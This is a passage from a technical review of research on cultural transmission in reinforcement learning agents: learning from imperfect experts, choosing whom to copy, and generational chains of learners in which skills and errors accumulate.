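Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from the agent's. They expect the agent to become selective, deciding what to learn from which expert and when to explore alone. *Goal Misgeneralization* also suggests more varied partners, but acknowledges that this has limits. Designers can only include the kinds of bad expert they think of, and an agent may still trust a kind it has never met.

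Some evidence suggests that imperfect experts can make a learner more selective. Ndousse and colleagues' learners waited until the experts had worked out the order before following them. But those learners could use the experts' colours as a guide, whereas a MEDAL-ADR agent can judge an expert only by the rewards the agent itself earns while following.

The proportion of bad experts would matter too. If half of them showed the worst five-goal order, an agent that followed blindly would earn zero on average, and an agent early in training might never learn to follow anyone. If only one in a thousand were bad, the agent would gain almost nothing by learning to recognise them. Training could sensibly start with reliable experts and introduce bad ones once the agent can follow and remember.

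ADR could control this schedule, but the CT score would be a poor guide. Suppose an anti-expert scores −20. The agent follows it to −20 if it stays, also scores −20 if it leaves halfway, and earns 0 alone. Then

CT = ½ · (−20 − 0)/(−20) + ½ · (−20 − 0)/(−20) = 1

The agent would get a perfect score for copying a harmful demonstration, and ADR would make its tasks harder. Dividing the agent's score by a correct expert's score, say 20, would give −1 instead.

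### Choosing among agents of unknown quality

*Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) studies whom to copy in a much simpler setting, a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions, each with an unknown average reward. One social agent can see the other agents' choices but not their rewards, and it does not know whether they are experts, choose at random or have different goals.

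The social agent could compare the others' choices with what it has learned from its own rewards. But it knows very little at first, when advice would be most useful, so it may reject good examples or follow bad ones. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore also measure the entropy, or randomness, of each agent's choices, which does not depend on the social agent's experience. With four actions, an agent that chooses uniformly at random has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that chooses one action 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent has about 0.24 bits. Entropy can thus help identify a random agent before the social agent knows which action is best.

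Low entropy doesn't prove expertise, because an agent can be consistently wrong. The learner's own rewards are still needed to recognise that case. The method combines the two measures in a framework called free energy minimisation. In its general form, for a problem with a single state, the quantity to minimise is

F(π) = E_π[(1/α) · log(π(a)/p₀(a)) − U(a)]

where π is a candidate policy, p₀ is a reference policy, U(a) is the usefulness of action *a*, and α sets the balance between them. A policy is penalised for departing from the reference unless the departure is useful enough. Mirzaei and colleagues use the divergence from a reference policy to check other agents' behaviour against the learner's own evidence.

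They measure performance by regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best action:

R_T = T · μ* − Σ_t R_t

Here T is the number of trials, μ* is the best action's average reward and R_t is the reward on trial *t*. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best policy and report that its regret grows logarithmically. With logarithmic growth, going from 1,000 trials to 2,000 adds about as much regret as going from 500 to 1,000.

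Mirzaei and colleagues drop the assumption, made by earlier methods of this kind, that the other agents on average choose the best action more often than chance. Their method allows for agents that are irrelevant or even misleading. In their simulations, the social agent identified the relevant agents even when others were random or suboptimal. It also learned more from relevant agents that were not experts than it could alone, while most related methods failed in this case.

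The results show that an agent can choose whom to copy without seeing anyone else's rewards. They are weaker evidence for DeepMind's proposal, because Mirzaei and colleagues designed the selection rule, while MEDAL-ADR would have to learn one from reward. Their learner also works on a bandit problem, where there is no route to remember. It sees the other agents' actions directly and can compare several agents over many trials, whereas MEDAL-ADR usually has one expert per episode and must infer what the expert is doing from its movements.

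Entropy alone would not help MEDAL-ADR with an anti-expert that repeats one wrong circuit, because the anti-expert's choices are as regular as a good expert's. The comparison with the agent's own rewards would be the useful part of the method.

### An open world where watching made no difference

A learner can also fail to gain anything from a good expert. Ye and colleagues looked for cultural transmission in Multi-Agent Craftax, a simplified game in the style of Minecraft. Players collect resources, make tools, find food and water, and fight zombies and skeletons. Many of the game's 22 achievements depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a table and a table to make a pickaxe. Each achievement earns 1 point the first time, and changes in health add or subtract a little.

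Each player sees an area of 7 × 9 squares. If another player is in view, the learner also receives that player's position, direction, possessions and health. This is far more information about an expert than MEDAL-ADR's LIDAR provides.

Ye and colleagues first trained experts with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then placed a new learner among them and updated only the learner's weights. Some learners could always see the experts, some could see them only for the first 50 steps of each episode, and some never could. They also trained learners with an auxiliary loss based on the one by Ndousse and colleagues, but trained the network to predict only the other players. Predicting the learner's own surroundings as well had made performance significantly worse.

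The experts averaged 15.84 achievements. The learners' averages were as follows.

| Experts visible | No auxiliary loss | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15.44 ± 1.28 | Not reported |
| First 50 steps | 14.68 ± 1.31 | 15.12 ± 1.29 |
| Whole episode | 14.44 ± 1.37 | 15.44 ± 1.35 |
| CT score | −0.056 ± 0.083 | −0.010 ± 0.080 |

Ye and colleagues give the two CT scores in this order in their text but reverse them in a table caption. The averages show that the text is correct. Without the auxiliary loss,

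CT = ½ · (14.44 − 15.44)/15.84 + ½ · (14.68 − 15.44)/15.84 ≈ −0.056

With the loss and the same solo score of 15.44, the result is about −0.010. Both results are close to zero relative to their uncertainty, so the experiment provides no evidence that seeing the experts helped or hurt.

These scores also measure something different from DeepMind's, because Ye and colleagues train a separate agent for each condition instead of testing one network under all three. Their scores therefore mix what an agent learned in its weights during training with what it picked up during the test episode.

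### Too far apart, or too little to learn?

Ye and colleagues suspect that the players saw each other too rarely. A learner can't copy a player outside its view, and the auxiliary loss provides no useful signal about that player either. The team checked the network's predictions and found them sensible. In one example, the network correctly predicted how another player's relative position would shift when the agent itself moved.

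To test the explanation, Ye and colleagues rewarded players for staying close together. The players learned to follow each other but completed fewer achievements. Players that shared their rewards also stayed closer together than usual and achieved less. Staying close was therefore not enough to improve performance.

These tests do not rule out the explanation. All the players appear to have still been learning, so they may have stayed close to others with little to teach. The bonus also rewarded them for being together whether or not they learned anything, and staying together left them less time to explore and collect resources. A better test would start the learner near a strong expert and keep the usual reward.

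The small gap between the experts and the solo learners is a more convincing explanation. It limits the CT score to about 0.025, while the uncertainty in the measured scores was about 0.08, so the experiment could not have detected transmission even if the learners had acquired everything the experts knew.

The gap was small, probably because the experts had learned by the same method as the solo learners. All the experiments ran for 100 million steps, so by the end a solo learner may have had about as much practice as an expert. Watching an expert might still have helped a beginner learn faster, but final scores can't show this. Comparing the learners after, say, 10 million steps would be more informative.

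A stronger expert would also help. Ye and colleagues mention an agent that completed around 90 per cent of the achievements in the single-player game after a billion steps. If an expert did as well in the shared world, it would average about 19.8 achievements. The maximum CT score for a learner that earns 15.44 alone would then be about 0.22, which is large enough to measure.

The knowledge Craftax requires may be another obstacle, because the steps for making a pickaxe are the same in every episode and a solo learner can store them in its weights. Experts could reveal where resources are, but unlike DeepMind's bot, they received no special information about the task.

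The experts also helped in a way that the CT score was designed to exclude. They remained in the world even when they were invisible, and the learner could use the tables and furnaces they made. All the learners therefore had the same access to tools, whether or not they could see the experts, but this also means the "solo" learners were not really working alone.

In a separate experiment with four players, more than 90 per cent of table uses involved a table built by another player. If players chose tables at random and all had built equally many, the figure would be 75 per cent. Sharing tools lets a player skip steps, and Ye and colleagues say this helps players reach harder achievements. But a player can use a table without learning to make one, so this benefit need not involve cultural transmission.

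### Where the DeepMind method applies

Ye and colleagues did not test the full MEDAL-ADR method, so their result doesn't show that it would fail in an open world. But their game does break several of the conditions that Bhoopchand and colleagues say their method assumes. Designers must be able to make the expert visible, hide it during training and generate many varied tasks. The method also takes the following for granted:

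- a first reward is fairly easy to find;
- the task requires no fine motor control;
- episodes are fairly short;
- no action has irreversible consequences;
- all the goals are visible;
- the rewarding order stays the same throughout an episode.

Craftax meets the first two conditions, since some achievements require no preparation and players choose from 17 simple actions. But players can die, and resources are often outside their view. Each achievement also gives a reward only once, so an agent gets little reward for repeating what it has just done beside an expert, unlike in GoalCycle3D.

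Bhoopchand and colleagues expect similar methods to work in other tasks that involve a repeated sequence of choices, such as cooking or navigation. Cooking fits this description only in part, because a robot that follows a chef also needs fine motor control and cannot undo steps such as cooking an egg. The chef may also make mistakes, which the published agent would probably repeat.

The evidence on human demonstrators does not reduce this concern, because it comes from one person who knew the correct order. Bhoopchand and colleagues also point out that a navigation task leaves little room for people to behave differently. A wider test would include people who hesitate, change their minds or have learned the wrong order.

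The method's need for good experts also limits where designers can use it. DeepMind could write a bot that knew the correct order because the team had written the game. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges that such a bot is not usually available in harder domains.

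## When the learner becomes the next expert

When researchers have no scripted expert, they can use a trained learner as the expert for a new learner, which later becomes the expert for the next. If each learner adds to what it learned from its expert, skill can build up over generations, which researchers call cultural accumulation.

A pure follower would end such a chain at once, because it has nothing to show when it acts alone. Suppose more generally that each agent keeps a fraction ρ of what its predecessor knew and discovers *d* new things for itself. Then

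K_{m+1} = ρ · K_m + d

where K_m is the amount that generation *m* knows. If ρ is less than 1, the chain levels off at d/(1 − ρ). With three discoveries per generation, it stays at 3 if nobody keeps anything, levels off at 6 if each agent keeps half, and reaches 30 if each keeps 90 per cent. Real discoveries probably get harder as the easy ones run out, so the last figure is optimistic.

Discovery also matters, because with *d* = 0 no generation can know more than the first expert. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) examines a related puzzle about populations in a changing world. Alan Rogers found in simulations that adding copying, which took less effort than learning individually, left a population's average fitness no higher than individual learning alone. Copiers do well while most others explore. As copiers multiply, more of them copy out-of-date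 behaviour, until they do no better than explorers.

### Generations within an episode

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Jonathan Cook, Chris Lu and colleagues built chains of reinforcement learning agents in two ways. In the first, in-context accumulation, all generations share the same fixed weights and differ only in their memory. An episode consists of several trials of one task, and the agent keeps its memory when the environment resets between trials.

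The network first has to learn how to use a predecessor. It trains beside an oracle, an agent that sees the full state of the environment. At each step of trial *k*, counting from 0, the oracle is visible with probability

p_obs = 1 − k/(K − 1)

where K is the number of trials. With four trials, the probabilities are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If a trial lasts 30 steps, the learner sees the oracle for about 30, 20, 10 and 0 of them. The oracle's absences in the third trial last only three steps on average, so the last trial is the real test of memory. The network also receives the trial number as an input, so it can learn when to expect the oracle to disappear. DeepMind's agent had no such warning.

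Cook and colleagues also make the oracle unreliable by corrupting its information about the environment, so that it sometimes heads purposefully for the wrong place. This should teach the learner that the agent it watches may be mistaken, which MEDAL-ADR had no chance to learn.

After training, the oracle is gone for good and the chain begins:

1. The agents of a new generation start with empty memories, each in its own copy of the same task.
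2. A predecessor acts beside each of them, and fades from view over the trials as the oracle did.
3. The system saves each agent's memory at the start of its last trial.
4. The agent that earns the most in its last trial becomes the next predecessor.
5. The system restores that agent's saved memory at the start of every trial, so that it in effect keeps repeating its last one.

The predecessor cannot see its successors, because its training taught it to expect no company in a final trial.

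### A chain of two generations

In Memory Sequence, the simplest of the three tasks, the agent has to predict a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits, each with three possible values. The agent earns 1 point for a correct prediction and loses 1 point for a wrong one, which also ends the trial.

Suppose the sequence begins 2, 1, 3, 3, 1, 2, 2. For simplicity, assume that each generation has one agent, that agents never forget, and that a successor sees each of its predecessor's predictions before making its own. The first agent's predecessor has an empty memory, so watching it is little help.

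| Generation | Trial | Chance of seeing the predecessor | Predictions (the last is wrong) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 2, 1, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2, 1, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 2, 1, 3, 3, 1, 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2, 1, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1 | 6 |

The second agent starts by copying everything its predecessor does, including the mistake at the fourth digit, where the predecessor keeps predicting 2. Copying gives it three correct digits immediately, but it then has to stop copying at the fourth. A third agent would start with six correct digits. A chain of agents that only copied would never get past three.

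Some knowledge also disappears between generations. By the end of its fourth trial, the first agent had ruled out 1 and 2 for the fourth digit, which left only 3. But the system had saved the agent's memory before that trial, and the agent never had another trial in which to use the answer. Its successor took two trials to work it out again.

### Generations in the weights

In the second method, in-weights accumulation, a generation lasts a whole training run. Each new network starts from random weights and trains in an environment that also contains the best agent of the previous generation, whose weights are frozen. The chance of seeing that agent falls linearly from 1 at the first training step to 0 at the last. The reward and the learning algorithm are the same as in solo training, so reward alone determines how much the new agent copies.

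This version needs no oracle. The first generation trains beside a network with random weights, which it can't learn anything from. The in-context version still trains the network beside an oracle with privileged information, and replaces that expert only after training.

Neither version needs an auxiliary loss, probably because other agents are easier to notice in these tasks than in GoalCycle and GoalCycle3D. In Cook's grid world, the learner sees only nine squares, and a separate input channel marks any agent in them.

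### Three tasks and a longer life

Besides Memory Sequence, Cook and colleagues used two tasks that involve choosing where to go:

- Goal Sequence adapts GoalCycle to a 7 × 7 grid with three types of goal. The agent has to visit them in a hidden order that does not repeat, so there is always more of the order to discover. A correct goal earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.
- In the Travelling Salesperson task, the agent has to visit every city by a short route without knowing all the cities' positions. There are six cities in the in-context version and 24 in the in-weights version.

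For a chain to count as a success, it has to beat a single agent with the same total experience:

R_T(generation G) > R_{G·T}(one agent)

Here R is the reward earned, T is the experience in one generation's lifetime, and G is the number of generations. This test is demanding because a chain could improve from one generation to the next and still learn slowly.

The solitary agents in the in-context tests trained with RL², once with episodes as long as one generation and once with episodes as long as the whole chain. Cook and colleagues averaged the results over ten random seeds and reported most of them as graphs.

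| Task | Generations within an episode | Generations in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Sequence | Beat both solitary agents and the noisy oracles | After one generation of accumulation, beat a solitary run five generations long |
| Goal Sequence | Clearly beat solitary learning | Beat a solitary run as long as four accumulation steps |
| Travelling Salesperson | Kept improving well beyond the solitary agent with short episodes | Beat a solitary run five generations long after two generations, then improved little |

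In one example from the Travelling Salesperson task, the route shrank by 36 per cent, from 20.6 in generation 0 to 17.4 in generation 4 and 13.1 in generation 7. The units are unclear. The cities lie in a square with sides of length 1, where a round trip through six cities can be at most about 8.5 long, so these lengths must use another scale or come from the version with 24 cities.

The chains win this comparison because real agents make poor use of long episodes. An ideal solitary learner would beat a chain, since it remembers all its own experience, while a successor gets only what its predecessor shows. In Memory Sequence, a solitary agent with perfect memory would predict about 15 digits correctly by its sixteenth trial. A chain of four equally good agents with four trials each, copying as in the example, would reach about 12. But in the Travelling Salesperson task, the RL² agent with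 the longer episodes hardly learned at all, so only the one with short episodes was left to compare.

In the in-weights version, Cook and colleagues blame primacy bias, the tendency of a network to settle too early on what it learned first. A new generation escapes this because it starts with a fresh network and a good example to watch. To test this explanation, they reset the last two layers of a solitary agent's policy network in Memory Sequence. This helped too, and combining resets with generations worked better than either alone, so a fresh start probably accounts for only part of the gain. In the combined version, only the second generation started entirely from scratch. Later ones apparently kept their predecessors' other layers, in which case some skill passed directly through the weights.

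*Time Without Death* (2026) points out that evolutionary and population-based methods pass on exact copies of genes or weights. In a chain based on observation, each successor has to reconstruct the skill from behaviour, and can lose or change some of it. The paper lists Cook's work among the closest research on machine culture.

The comparison also favours the chains because the formula counts the experience of only one agent per generation, although each generation contains several. In the in-context Travelling Salesperson task there are three, so the whole chain uses three times the experience counted. Choosing the best of the three also gives the next generation a better example than an average agent would, and Cook and colleagues describe no such selection for the solitary agents.

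### Trusting a predecessor too much or too little

Cook and colleagues varied the oracle's accuracy in Memory Sequence and measured how well the resulting agents accumulated knowledge. Agents trained with a very accurate oracle did worse than those trained with a moderately noisy one. The team attributes this to over-reliance. When copying nearly always works during training, the agent gets little practice finding the next digit itself, so a chain of such agents adds little knowledge. When the oracle was too random, the agents never learned to use a predecessor, so each generation started almost from scratch.

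In the earlier formula, an accurate oracle lowers *d* and a random one lowers ρ, so the best expert for a chain of learners is different from the best expert for one learner. Ndousse and colleagues' learners earned more reward beside near-optimal experts than beside imperfect ones, but no other agents had to learn from those learners afterwards.

The best oracle accuracy also depends on the task. In Goal Sequence, it was higher, though still not perfect. The agent there has to find another agent and stay with it, which is harder than reading its predictions, and a noisy oracle gives it less incentive to do so.

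Even with well-chosen noise, agents still depended somewhat on their predecessors. Each generation's score in Goal Sequence typically dropped slightly in its last trial or two, when the predecessor was mostly or entirely out of sight. The agents could repeat most of what they had learned and still did better than the previous generation. But their successors watch only the last trial, so anything an agent can do only with its predecessor present is not passed on.

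A fixed schedule doesn't account for whether a particular agent is ready to manage alone, and Cook and colleagues suggest learning when to switch between copying and exploring. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes one way to do this for a single learner. The agent has a fixed record of the states an expert passed through but not of the expert's actions, which the agent infers from its own exploration. Throughout training, it compares its own performance with the quality of the expert's guidance. It learns from the expert where that guidance is still useful, and from its own experience elsewhere.

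This agent's returns were up to 130 per cent higher than those of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns without an expert. In a chain, the same comparison could let a strong generation stop copying a weak predecessor early. But the agent gets no practice at recall, because the expert's record is always available.

### Errors that pass down the chain

A scripted bot gives every learner demonstrations of the same quality. In a chain, only the first generation learns from an independent source, and each later generation can learn the mistakes of the one before it. If DeepMind's agent had been part of a chain, its successor would have watched it repeat the wrong order.

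Cook's method has some protection against this. The noisy oracle teaches the agents not to rely completely on what they see, the predecessor's disappearance forces them to act on what they have learned, and choosing the best agent removes many bad examples. In Memory Sequence, the agents see the whole previous generation instead of only its best member. The in-context version shows them that generation sorted by performance, so they can learn which members to rely on.

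The task itself can also protect against copied mistakes. In Memory Sequence, a copied mistake ends the trial at once, so the agent learns exactly where its predecessor went wrong. A detour in the Travelling Salesperson task is harder to notice. The reward for a move of length *x* to a new city is 1 − x/√2, so a long move of 0.9 still earns 0.36 points, while a short one of 0.2 earns 0.86. A successor that inherits the long move still gets a positive reward and has to explore to discover that another order is better. Choosing the best agent would not help if the whole generation had copied the same detour.

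Cook and colleagues did not measure how long such errors last. They varied the oracle's noise, which showed how unreliable teachers in training affect a chain's overall progress, but they did not trace any particular mistake from one generation to the next. The in-weights Travelling Salesperson agents improved little after two generations, and the routes in the in-context version used fewer and fewer of the possible connections between cities. Both results would be consistent with inherited limitations, but they could equally mean that the agents were approaching a good solution. A direct test would start one chain with a predecessor that makes a known detour and another with one that doesn't, and count the generations until the two perform equally well.

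### Later experiments with generations

Nobody appears to have replicated Cook's chains in a larger environment. Later reinforcement learning work tests a single handover from expert to learner, as Keßler and colleagues did in their grid world. The Craftax result of Ye and colleagues suggests that a chain in a larger environment might fail at the first handover.

The closest measurements of inherited limitations come from agents that pass on written advice. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes a model that infers the rules of simple video games from its own play and from messages. In one experiment, which used ten games, each agent played for two lives and then wrote advice for the next agent, over ten generations. The researchers scored learning from 0 to 1 by how quickly an agent completed the levels. Excluding two games that the first generation had already mastered, later generations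 scored 0.44 to 0.57 higher than the first.

In two of the games, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One of these games can be won either by eliminating attackers or by recapturing damaged bases, but a message could describe only one strategy. Although the advice wasn't wrong, successors that read it tended not to explore the other strategy. The reversal in the second game is weaker evidence about inheritance, because a single bad push could make a level impossible, so even an agent with the right rules could fail within its two lives.

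False advice had a clearer effect in a separate test with only one handover. A human player and a model both read a false warning about harmless green blocks and avoided them completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times. This kind of error is especially likely to last, because an agent that avoids the blocks can't find out that they are safe.

This experiment doesn't meet Cook's standard for accumulation, because it compares later generations with a first generation that had only two lives. A solitary version of the model could solve all ten games within ten lives, which is the combined experience of five generations.

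Reward may even keep an arbitrary behaviour in place. Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, study learning agents that chop wood or mine stone and sell it to a market. A sale succeeds only if the market correctly predicts what the agent is offering. If the market expects everyone in a group to sell wood, a skilled miner in that group may earn more by selling wood too, which confirms the expectation. They propose that new agents learn such conventions and continue them after the original agents have gone. An agent that checked its predecessors' behaviour against its own reward would not detect a problem, because departing from the convention lowers its reward.

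Useful discoveries can outlast their source in the same way. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could learn a strategy from machine players in the first generation and then from one another. In 9 of 15 populations, people learned the machines' strategy in every later generation. Ninety per cent of the first learners chose to watch a machine, and by the last generation every player's chain of demonstrators led back to a machine, so a mistake shared by the machines would have spread just as far.

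*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The models propose answers and check one another's work, and the best answers enter a shared memory of limited size. Each model then trains to make those answers more probable, so the knowledge ends up in its weights. The method reportedly produced cumulative gains on four reasoning benchmarks. Checking answers before storing them helps prevent models from inheriting errors, but not if all the models make the same mistake.

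*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) uses a stricter method for counting the resources agents use. In each round, an agent can revise one of its own skills, copy a skill from another agent, or do neither, and learning draws on the same allowance as acting. The study compares populations whose agents can copy each other against the same number of agents working alone, with equal total resources for each population. It also looks for skills that one agent revised and another then copied and revised again. For Cook's chains, this method would count the resources used by every member of each generation, and tracing individual skills in the same way could show which mistakes were passed on with them.
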